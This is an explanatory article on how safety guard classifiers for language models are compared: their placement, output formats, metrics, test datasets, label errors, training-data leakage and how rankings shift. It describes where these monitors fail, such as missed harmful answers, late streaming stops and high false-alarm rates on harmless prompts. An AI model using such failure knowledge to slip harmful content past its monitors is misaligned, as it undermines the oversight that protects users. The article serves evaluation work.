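# Evaluating and ranking safety guard models for LLM content moderation

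## What guard models do and what a comparison measures

A guard model is a classifier that checks whether a user's prompt, a language model's answer, or both are harmful. Developers of chatbots and other applications use guards as filters around a larger language model, called the protected model. The two are separate programs, so a developer can replace the guard without retraining the protected model. Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023, and other developers have since published many open guards, often with a table showing the new model outscoring its competitors. Choosing a guard means comparing these scores, which depend on much besides the guard itself.

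### Where the guard sits

An input guard classifies the prompt before the protected model receives it. An output guard classifies the answer, usually with the prompt in view. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) reports that most production systems now have guards on both sides because some harm appears only in the answer. In its example, the prompt is a harmless question about pesticide toxicity, but several paragraphs into the answer the model gives a synthesis route, which an input guard cannot catch.

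The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) shows both jobs in one example. A user uploads a photograph of a place and asks how to steal money from it. The protected model replies that it cannot help plan theft. The guard takes the photograph, question and reply together and returns three lines, which label the user's message unsafe, the response safe, and the category illegal activity. In a second run, the protected model answers the same question with a plan involving a disguise and a fake ID. The guard then labels both the message and the response unsafe and adds fraud to the categories.

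An input guard would have stopped the question both times, while an output guard would have let the refusal through and stopped the plan. Prompt classification and response classification are therefore different tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other. On the WildGuard test set, NVIDIA reports an F1 (a combined error measure, defined below) of 0.85 for prompts and 0.77 for responses. Some guards do only one task per call. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard*, the model classifies the prompt when it receives only a prompt, and classifies the response instead when the caller supplies one.

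Most output guards need the complete answer, so if a chatbot displays words as it produces them, the user may read the harmful part before the verdict arrives. Streaming guards score the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). HaloGuard 2.0 stops the answer when the probability of harm reaches 0.975 at a single token, or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. Lenin and colleagues point out two errors specific to streaming guards. The guard may stop an answer that would have continued harmlessly, or it may stop only after the harmful passage is on the screen. A benchmark that records only whether the guard fired at some point counts the late stop as a success.

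After a guard model returns a verdict, the application can block the exchange, replace the rest of the answer with something safe, or send the case to a human reviewer. The guard's test score measures only its verdicts, not what the application does with them.

### What comes out of a guard

Llama Guard generates text. Its instructions list 14 hazard categories, and it replies with "safe", or with "unsafe" and the codes of the violated categories (Mozilla.ai, *Llama Guard*). WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, also generates text, but in one pass it classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful (Mozilla.ai, *WildGuard*). The word "safe" or "unsafe" alone gives no score, but for Llama Guard 3, a tester can convert the probability of the first output token into an unsafe score and apply a threshold to it (Microsoft,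 *Llama Guard 3 8B*).

Other guards return numbers by design. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model of the same name that gives each of 14 harm categories its own probability and keeps those at 0.5 or above. Somebody then has to decide how to combine the category results into one verdict. GLiGuard labels a prompt unsafe if it keeps any category other than "benign", even when the model's separate safe-or-unsafe classifier judges the prompt safe. Mistral's Shieldstral avoids this problem by taking one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a text promotes violence, and returning one score between 0 and 1.

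Models of a third kind write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy the developer has written, works through it in prose and ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", without a probability (*gpt-oss-safeguard*, again from Mozilla.ai). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 let the developer turn reasoning on or off. Reasoning takes time and does not always help. On COSA, a benchmark of custom policies, NVIDIA reports that reasoning raised Nemotron's score from 0.72 to 0.83 in the game-development setting and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in film production.

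Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, can label content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application's rules apply. Most test sets have only two labels, so a tester must count controversial items as either harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode). On the Aegis prompt set, the largest version of the model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode scores higher, with an F1 of 82.8 compared with 68.9 in strict mode.

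The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard a headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets, but a note under the table explains that this average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each set. In a single mode throughout, the model averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose). PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has only one mode, averages 87.0 in the same table, below the mixed figure but above both single-mode figures. A deployed guard cannot switch modes this way because it has no way to identify which benchmark a prompt resembles.

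The effect can be even larger. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards on 79,331 prompts and ranked them by recall, the share of harmful items that a guard flags. Qwen3Guard's 4B version came first, with 83.97%, when they counted "controversial" as harmful. When they counted it as harmless, the same outputs put the model tenth, with recall of 46.75%, while precision rose from 68.79% to 89.12%. Neither mapping is wrong, but readers can learn almost nothing about this model from a ranking that doesn't state which one it used.

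### The main open families

The table lists the families that appear most often in comparisons, with the newest version of each in late 2026. Model sizes are in billions of parameters ("B"). Sizes and dates come from the developers' pages and from surveys of existing guards in the benchmark paper *TRACE* (2026) and in *Shieldstral* by Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026).

| Family and developer | Newest version | Output | Policy |
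|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Llama Guard 4, 12B, 2025; text and images | verdict word, category codes | fixed categories |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 7B, 2024 | three yes-or-no verdicts | fixed |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | up to 27B for text, 2024; 4B for images, 2025 | score | surveys disagree |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 4.1, 8B | yes or no, optional reasoning | accepts the user's criteria |
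| Nemotron guards (NVIDIA) | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, 4B, June 2026; text and images | verdict words, optional reasoning | accepts the user's policy |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6B, 4B and 8B, September 2025 | three classes; a streaming variant scores tokens | fixed |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20B and 120B, October 2025 | reasoning, then a verdict | the user must supply one |
| HaloGuard (Astroware AI) | 1.0 for prompts, 0.8B and 4B; 2.0 for responses, 0.8B, 2026 | label (1.0); probability per token (2.0) | fixed set of 46 policies |

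IBM presents Granite Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for version 3.3. Ollama, which distributes the model, documents its yes-or-no format and user-written criteria. Calvi and colleagues mark ShieldGemma's policy as changeable, while *TRACE* lists the model as not supporting custom categories. The two sources may define customization differently.

Several of this year's new guard models are small. Shieldstral has 3B parameters, PolicyLM 1.7B and GLiGuard 0.3B. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced PolicyLM in October. The model scores a text against several categories of the user's policy in one pass. A comparison needs to name each model's exact version and size, because the family name is a poor guide to quality. In the Qwen team's table, Llama Guard 3 averages 79.4 on English prompts, while the newer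 Llama Guard 4 averages 75.9.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Most comparisons reduce the guard's output to "harmful" or "harmless" and set it beside a label that people or other models have given the item. Four outcomes are possible. A true positive is a harmful item that the guard flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. A false positive is a harmless item that the guard flags, and a true negative is a harmless item that it lets through. Here are invented counts for a test set of 1,000 items:

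| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 true positives | 40 false negatives | 200 |
| Harmless | 80 false positives | 720 true negatives | 800 |

Writing TP, FN, FP and TN for the four counts, the usual rates are:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 160 / 200 = 80%. The miss rate is the remainder, 20%.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 80 / 800 = 10%.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 160 / 240 = 66.7%, the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
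- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which works out to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 320 / 440 = 72.7%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a guard that flags almost nothing cannot get a high F1. The formula does not use true negatives. Papers report F1 as a fraction or a percentage.

Recall and the false-alarm rate each use only one row of the table. Precision and F1 combine the rows, so they also depend on prevalence, the share of harmful items in the set. Suppose the same guard, still with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, classifies 10,000 items of which 200 are harmful. It raises 980 false alarms, so precision drops to 14% and F1 to 24%.

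### What has to match before two scores compare

A model's average score depends on which test sets are included, even when its score on each set stays the same. Llama Guard 4 averages 75.9 over the seven prompt sets in the Qwen team's table, but Zaratiana and colleagues report an average of 82.5 over five. The difference comes entirely from leaving out ToxicChat and the first version of Aegis, on which Llama Guard 4 scores poorly. The Qwen team's figures for the remaining five sets also average 82.5.

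Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library stores benchmark results for many guards and assigns a "cohort" to each result. Under the rule in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they share the dataset revision, the label mapping, the metric, the threshold policy and the harness (the program that runs the test). For instance, ToxicChat has two revisions in circulation, so a score on one can't be compared with a score on the other. The library never ranks scores from different cohorts in the same column, and it shows a missing result as a dash instead of a zero.

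Different versions or subsets of a dataset can share a name. Lenin and colleagues found two prompt scores for PolyGuard-Qwen on the multilingual PolyGuard set, 87.1 in one source and 85.9 in another that used its own selection of items. They mark scores from the second source as indicative only. The 1.2-point difference is much larger than HaloGuard 2.0's lead of 0.06 points over the two larger Qwen3Guard models on English responses.

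The policy text matters most for guards that take a policy as input, because changing the policy changes the classifier. Calvi and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard on text, tied with their own model for the highest score. Harsh and colleagues report an F1 of 38.0% for it and rank it thirteenth of 14 models by recall. The two tests used different data, and the scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap is due to the policy wording or the reasoning setting.

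The prompt template, the fixed wording and markers around the text under test, can also affect results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page says the model will not work correctly outside the format OpenAI trained it on. WildGuard needs its own instruction wrapper. A harness that gives every guard the same generic template may be measuring which guards still work with the wrong template, even though using one template for all looks fair.

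Guards that generate text sometimes produce output from which the harness can't extract a verdict. Mozilla.ai's wrappers for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard count these outputs as harmful. Its Llama Guard wrapper looks for the word "unsafe" and counts everything else as safe. Harsh and colleagues drop the failed items. Counting failures as harmful can raise both recall and false alarms, while counting them as safe can lower both. Dropping them leaves each guard with a slightly different test set, perhaps without the items that were hardest for it.

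For guards that return a score, a comparison must also set the threshold by one rule. Calvi and colleagues use 0.5 for both Shieldstral and ShieldGemma. Lenin and colleagues found that picking the best threshold separately for each benchmark inflated F1 by about three points, and chose not to do it. They did choose their single stopping rule on the same benchmarks they scored. To measure how much this affected their results, they also chose the rule on half of each benchmark and scored the other half, and the average fell from 83.6 to 83.3.

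Mozilla.ai's published results show that even a strict comparison rule leaves some details uncontrolled. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, its harness gives false-alarm rates of 13% for Llama Guard, 44% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 79% for WildGuard. All three results use the same metric, harness and threshold policy, which is to accept each guard's own verdict. However, the dataset revision is listed as "unspecified" in every row, and the wrappers still treat unreadable outputs in opposite ways. Such details probably don't explain differences this large, but they could explain a difference of one or two points.

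## Test sets, labels and leaked training data

Most published guard comparisons reuse some of the same nine public datasets. A guard's score on a dataset is how often it agrees with the dataset's labellers. The labelling rules and the kinds of text differ across the nine datasets.

### The datasets that recur

| Dataset | What the guard judges | Where the labels come from | Test items | Share harmful |
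|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | prompts | OpenAI's annotators, using OpenAI's categories | 1,680 | 31% |
| ToxicChat | prompts from real chatbot users | researchers, partly with automatic tools | about 5,000 | about 7% |
| Aegis 2.0 | prompts and responses | annotators; language models for some items | 1,964 prompts, 852 responses | mixed |
| WildGuardTest | prompts, responses and refusals | annotators | 1,725 prompts, each with a response | 44% of prompts |
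| HarmBench | prompts, or models' answers to them | researchers wrote each prompt as a harmful request | a few hundred | all prompts |
| SimpleSafetyTests | prompts | researchers wrote each prompt as a harmful request | 100 | all |
| BeaverTails | responses | crowdworkers | several thousand | over half |
| SafeRLHF | responses | annotators, with three grades of severity | differs between papers | about half |
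| XSTest | prompts | researchers wrote each prompt to fit its label | 450 | 44% |

The sizes of Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest come from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025). The other counts are for the public releases, and testers often draw a smaller sample.

HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain no harmless prompts, so a guard cannot raise a false alarm on them. Precision is therefore always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall. A guard that catches 90 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests gets an F1 of 94.7%, and a program that flags every text gets 100%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on HaloGuard 2.0's predecessor, averages F1 over seven datasets, including HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. XSTest can be used to measure false alarms, because it has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, along with 200 harmful prompts for contrast.

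BeaverTails and SafeRLHF come from the same group at Peking University, so doing well on both is weaker evidence than doing well on two unrelated sets.

### Collections built from them

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) collects 40 safety datasets in one Python library and compares guards by F1. It covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports scores of 86% and 85% for its four best Granite Guardian models, while the NVIDIA and Meta guards in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%. Using 40 datasets reduces the effect of a lucky result on any one of them, but GuardBench takes its labels from those datasets, so any errors in the labels carry over.

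GuardSet-X starts from written rules instead. The dataset is also called *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and, in the NeurIPS proceedings, *PolyGuard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It is unrelated to PolyGuard-Qwen, the multilingual guard. Kang and colleagues gathered more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including platform rules, the EU AI Act and bar associations' guidance for lawyers, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. They then had language models with few safety restrictions write texts that break a given rule, and used a further prompt to turn these into harmless texts on the same topic. The label of each of the roughly 100,000 items therefore comes from the instruction that produced it.

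Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards on the result, and four of them came first in at least one domain. Granite Guardian 3B led in finance, law and education; the 5B version led in human resources and code; MDJudge 2 led in cybersecurity; and LLM Guard, a filter based on GPT-4o, led in social media.

GuardZoo replaces all the labels from its source datasets. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) took 32,460 items from nine datasets. The largest contributors were Aegis 2.0 (9,219), WildGuard's collection (6,939), ToxicChat (4,984) and BeaverTails (4,425). They merged the sources' categories into 15, then had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each label every item as safe or unsafe and list the categories it violated. Mo and colleagues accepted the result when all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, as they did for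 20,133 items. Human annotators decided the other 12,327. Just over half of the set, 16,423 items, is labelled unsafe.

The three models disagreed on those 12,327 items, which are 38% of the total. This doesn't show how many labels changed, because in some cases all three models labeled a text unsafe and disagreed only on the category, and a unanimous verdict can also contradict the original label. Mo and colleagues do not report the number of changed labels. They describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, although no human adjudicator reviewed the 62% of items on which the models agreed.

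*Safety-Flag* (2026) instead keeps the original labels from its seven datasets, converts them to "flag" or "do not flag" by a fixed rule, and reports an audit of that conversion on 150 items. The reasoning is that the datasets define unsafe content differently, and a single relabelling would hide those differences. Relabelling gives a cleaner test of one policy, while keeping the labels shows how a guard performs under several, though the average score then corresponds to none of them.

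### Guards marked wrong for following their own policy

A guard can apply its policy perfectly and still lose points if the test set defines harmful content differently. The paper behind the multilingual guard, *PolyGuard* (2025), has an unusually open example. Two of its test collections mix harmful and innocuous prompts, so each prompt needed a label. GPT-4o produced two sets of labels for the same prompts, one using Llama Guard 3's instructions and the other using those of the first Aegis guard.

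GuardSet-X shows how large the effect can be. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 0.835 on its cybersecurity items and 0.053 on items that break the EU AI Act. Across all 19 guards, the average F1 on Instagram's rules is 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Nearly every guard's policy covers hate speech, but probably few developers considered fake Instagram profiles. Kang and colleagues also tested four generations of Llama Guard on the Instagram rules, and average F1 rose from 0.294 to 0.605. The score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the last two versions. At least part of the overall improvement therefore came from a wider policy rather than better judgement within the old one.

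Kang and colleagues interpret the guards' low recall on social media (0.479, with precision at 0.701) as a conservative bias, meaning that guards tend to avoid false alarms even when that means missing harm. Gaps in the guards' policies would produce the same numbers, and the spread between categories makes that explanation at least as likely.

Such differences can change which guard is ahead. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and Llama Guard 4 on samples of the common datasets. gpt-oss-safeguard had the higher F1 on XSTest (0.93 to 0.83), but Llama Guard 4 had the higher F1 on ToxicChat (0.49 to 0.32). The two datasets differ in more than their definitions of harm, so those definitions probably explain only part of the reversal.

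Some items have no correct label. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators judge texts involving Southeast Asian customs. The annotators disagreed more on these texts, such as those criticizing Thailand's royal family, than on generic topics. Items without a clear majority were labelled "sensitive". Guards have no such class, so Tasawong and colleagues count a sensitive prompt as harmless and a sensitive response as harmful. That choice is defensible, but a guard that classifies them the opposite way loses points on both tasks. A developer learns most from the datasets whose definition of harm is closest to the application's.

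### Wrong labels

Other labels are wrong under any policy. Suppose the errors are random, so that a share *e* of the labels is flipped without regard to the item or the guard's verdict. A guard with true accuracy *a* then matches the label in two ways. Either both are right, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *e*) of cases, or both are wrong, which happens in (1 − *a*)*e*. Adding these gives

measured accuracy = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *a*

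Subtracting one guard's measured accuracy from another's removes the first *e*, which leaves

measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap

Random label errors shrink the measured gap between guards. If two guards are truly 90% and 80% accurate and 10% of the labels are wrong, they score 82% and 74%, a gap of 8 points instead of 10. If 25% of the labels are wrong, they score 70% and 65%. The better guard still leads on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from sampling error.

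The formula is for accuracy. Label errors can lower measured recall much more when harmful items are rare. In a set of 1,000 prompts with ToxicChat's 7% share of harmful prompts, 70 are harmful. If 2% of all labels are flipped at random, about 19 harmless prompts are labeled harmful and one or two harmful ones are labeled harmless. The test set then lists about 87 harmful prompts, 19 of them mislabeled, so a guard that classifies every prompt correctly has a measured recall of only 79%.

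The available audits suggest error rates well above 2%. Suleymanov and colleagues overturned 14.67% of the labels on 150 sampled BeaverTails items and 14.44% on 270 sampled ToxicChat items. If those errors were random, the measured gap between two models would be about 71% of the true gap. But they rechecked only items that their own system had flagged as harmful, so they could not find harmful texts that both the system and the dataset had labeled harmless. The system's policy also shaped which labels they reviewed.

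The audit in *HaloGuard 1.0* has a similar bias. Its developers reviewed 1,420 of the guard's apparent failures and attributed 51.5% of them to wrong labels. That proportion is plausible, since *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, cites earlier work in which roughly half of the top models' remaining mistakes on ImageNet were not real mistakes. But reviewing only failures can only raise the guard's score, because it leaves out items where the guard and the label were both wrong. The developers also judged by their own policy, so some of the labels they counted as wrong may instead reflect the policy differences discussed earlier.

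Label errors that favour one guard can reverse a ranking. Suppose guard A is right on 900 of 1,000 items and guard B on 860, but 30 labels are wrong, all on items where B makes the same mistake as the label and A does not. A's measured score falls to 870 and B's rises to 890, so wrong labels on 3% of the items have turned A's four-point lead into a two-point deficit. This can happen when a language model helps label the test set and one of the guards learned from that model, or from the same rules.

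In other fields, label errors have led people to select the worse model, according to research described in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). *Hard or Mislabeled?* also cites an audit of ten widely used test sets in which such errors could change the ranking of models.

### Training data that resembles the test

Guard developers train on the same public collections that testers use. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuardTrain, the companion of WildGuardTest, and used GPT-4.1 to add the harm categories. A guard trained on WildGuardTrain learns how that collection's prompts are worded and what its annotators count as harmful, which helps it on WildGuardTest even if no test item is in the training data.

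Mo and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much this helps, although they were studying something else. They set aside ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, then fine-tuned existing guards on 80% of the remaining GuardZoo items and tested them on the other 20%. Before this training, F1 ranged from 25.2 for Llama Guard 3 1B to 80.2 for Qwen3Guard-8B. After it, all eight fine-tuned guards scored between 89.8 and 91.4. Training on examples of the same kind as the test items, with labels from the same source, reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 55 points to 1.6.

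Four of the fine-tuned guards then faced the two datasets that Mo and colleagues had set aside:

| Fine-tuned guard | F1, familiar sources | F1, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 |

Llama Guard ranked last on familiar sources but first on unfamiliar ones, where Qwen3Guard-8B ranked last. ToxicChat's small share of harmful items lowers every guard's F1, so the size of the drop means little by itself. The ranking is more informative, and accuracy, which isn't lowered in the same way, also puts Llama Guard first and Qwen3Guard-8B last. The scores on familiar sources (the middle column) are too close to call this a reversal, but testing on those sources alone would not have revealed the 29-point gap between guards on unfamiliar ones.

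The patterns a model learns from a source may have nothing to do with harm. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examines benchmarks that pair an image with a request. In one of them, unsafe images tend to be larger than safe ones, and a rule based only on image size gets 82.3% of the labels right, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. Text datasets could have similar quirks, for instance in length or phrasing, and a guard trained on the same source would learn them.

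### Ten guards on old and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested how unfamiliar prompts affect guard models. It ran ten guards on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 newly written. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3% (95% confidence interval 83.4% to 87.1%), but its accuracy on the new prompts was 33.8%.

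| Guard | All prompts, % (95% interval) | Public, % | New, % | Fall, points | Fall on harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 (83.4–87.1) | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8 (80.8–84.8) | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0 (78.9–83.0) | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4 (59.9–64.8) | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
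| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.7 (58.2–63.3) | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9 (57.4–62.5) | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5 (52.9–58.0) | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | at most 5 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7 (52.2–57.2) | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | at most 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4 (45.9–51.0) | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | at most 3 |
| Llama Guard 7B (community version) | 38.0 (35.5–40.5) | – | – | – | – |

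The last column is calculated from Young's figures, not reported by Young, and it leads to different conclusions about several guards. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores much higher on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of all harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of the harmful ones. Its 26-point fall nearly disappears when only harmful prompts count. The column shows ranges because Young does not report each guard's verdicts on the ten new harmless prompts.

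(The counts of 500 and 10 rest on the total of 1,445. Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545, apparently because it includes 100 harmless prompts that never entered the results.)

Neither the mix nor the wording of its instructions can explain why Qwen3Guard, at the top of the table, lost at least 53 points on harmful prompts. Its overall accuracy varied by only one point across seven differently worded prompt templates, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

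Young suggests that public test prompts may have leaked into the training data. The timing makes this possible, since the largest public source of harmful prompts dates from 2022 and 2023. A change in the ranking of the three best guards may also be a sign of leakage. Qwen3Guard leads WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3, in that order, on public prompts, but the order is reversed on new prompts. If the new prompts were only harder, all three scores should have fallen without favouring Granite Guardian. However, with 145 new prompts and a margin of error of about eight points on each score, only the 13-point gap between Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard deserves much weight.

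The rival explanation is that the new prompts were harder, and Young's breakdown supports it. Averaged over the guards, the false-negative rate was between 8% and 24%, depending on the category, on prompts from the public JailbreakBench dataset, and about 45% on harmful prompts from the two other public sources. Since all of these prompts were public, difficulty can evidently change the false-negative rate by 20 to 40 percentage points without any difference in availability. The rate on the new groups of prompts was 74% to 88%. Young concedes that the new prompts may lean towards styles the study expected to succeed.

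The labels also may not match the guards' own policies. Young's examples of the new prompts include a customer who asks for a late refund after a death in the family, and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Both come from groups where the expected verdict was mostly refusal. Many guards would pass them because their policies do not prohibit such requests. The annotators agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this does not show that the guards follow the same policy.

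Leakage, difficulty and policy mismatch all push the scores in the same direction, and Young accepts that the data cannot prove contamination. A better test would use fresh prompts matched to the public ones in subject, directness and share of harmless items. If Qwen3Guard still fell by 50 points on those, difficulty would no longer be a good explanation. The study is strong evidence that a high score on public prompts does not carry over to the study's new ones, but it provides only weak evidence of the cause.

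Young's numbers give less support to the study's practical advice, which is to use Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B in deployments that expect unfamiliar attacks. Those two guards had the smallest drops, but they also flagged 34% and 36% of harmless prompts, against 9% for Qwen3Guard. On a test set where 135 of 145 prompts are harmful, a guard that flags almost anything appears to generalize well. In 11.1% of its outputs, Granite Guardian 3.2 also answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

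## Errors at a fixed threshold: why the choice of metric changes the order

The choice of metric can change which of two guards ranks higher, even when both classify the same items. Accuracy and F1 both count misses and false alarms but weight them differently, while recall leaves out false alarms and the false-alarm rate leaves out misses.

In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their guard with seven other open models on 3,195 user requests, 1,479 of them harmful. The order of two of those models depends on the metric. The recall and accuracy figures below are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-alarm counts.

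| Guard | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | about 86% | 29.3% | 78.4% | about 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | about 65% | 4.8% | 76.5% | about 81% |

Qwen3Guard ranks first on recall and F1, while gpt-oss-safeguard ranks first on accuracy and false-alarm rate. Only gpt-oss-safeguard received the policy the labels were based on, so the table is weak evidence of which model is better in general. Models with similar F1 scores can also have very different false-alarm rates. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a processor for running language models, reports that its 4B guard is within a point of Qwen3Guard-4B on F1 but flags 9.8% of harmless content, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

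Accuracy and F1 rank two guards in the same order when one guard has both fewer false alarms and fewer misses. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard-8B flags 5.9% of the harmless requests in the Iris test and catches about half of the harmful ones. gpt-oss-safeguard has fewer errors of both kinds, so its accuracy and F1 are higher.

When each guard is better on one error, the order depends on how many false alarms an extra catch is worth. Suppose a guard changes so that it catches one more harmful item and raises *k* more false alarms. Recall goes up whatever *k* is. Accuracy goes up only if *k* is below 1. For F1, let P be the number of harmful items in the test set. Since FN = P − TP, the formula becomes

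F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + P)

If a guard gains one true positive and *k* false positives, its F1 stays the same when *k* = 2/F1 − 1. A guard with an F1 of 50% can therefore add three false positives for each extra true positive without lowering its F1, while a guard with an F1 of 90% can add only about 1.2. It is hard to think of an application where the acceptable number of false positives depends on the guard's current score in this way.

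### Prevalence

Write π for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Harmful items that the guard flags make up a share π*r* of all items, and harmless items that it flags make up (1 − π)*f*, so

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table applies this to a guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column shows a program that never flags anything.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy with no flags |
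|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 92.5% | 50% |
| 7%, as in ToxicChat | 57.5% | 70.2% | 94.7% | 93% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 26.3% | 95.0% | 99% |

At 1% prevalence, about five of every six flags are wrong. Accuracy is still slightly higher than at 50% prevalence, because most items are harmless and the guard passes 95% of those. As *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out, correct verdicts on harmless items can keep accuracy high even when a classifier misses many of the harmful ones. A program that never flags anything has higher accuracy than the guard at this prevalence.

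Changing the share of harmful prompts in a test set can also reorder the guards. Ovalle and colleagues tested seven models on the OpenAI Moderation prompts, after removing those whose labels conflicted with the Iris policy, which left 390 harmful and 1,128 harmless prompts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, came first with an F1 of 0.900, Iris Content Guard came fourth with 0.873, and Shieldstral came last with 0.733. Ovalle and colleagues then duplicated harmful prompts at random until the two classes were equal in size. Iris Content Guard rose to first with 0.936, and Shieldstral rose to fifth with 0.886, ahead of both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. The models' verdicts were the same in both rankings. Balancing the set helps guards whose errors are mostly false alarms, because it increases the number of harmful prompts they correctly flag without adding false alarms.

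When a test set has few harmful items, a small number of false alarms can change precision considerably. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran their guard through two test programs on the same 945 responses, only 61 of which were harmful. Precision was 68.9% with one program and 56.8% with the other, which recorded 15 more false alarms and one more miss.

A developer who knows a guard's recall and false-alarm rate can calculate its precision on the application's traffic, as long as the items are similar in kind to those in the test. A published F1 score alone is not enough to calculate this.

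### Ranking by recall

Harsh and colleagues prioritized recall in their test of 14 guards on 79,331 items. The table shows eight of the guards, with each one's rank among all 14 in brackets. For false alarms, rank 1 means the lowest rate.

| Guard | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.0% (1) | 75.6% (2) | 70.4% (5) | 46.0% (13) |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77.3% (2) | 76.1% (1) | 73.4% (1) | 31.2% (9) |
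| WildGuard 7B | 73.8% (3) | 73.4% (3) | 70.7% (4) | 33.2% (11) |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 68.8% (5) | 72.6% (4) | 71.6% (2) | 25.1% (8) |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% (6) | 71.5% (6) | 71.0% (3) | 23.8% (6) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% (11) | 58.6% (10) | 64.8% (8) | 11.9% (4) |
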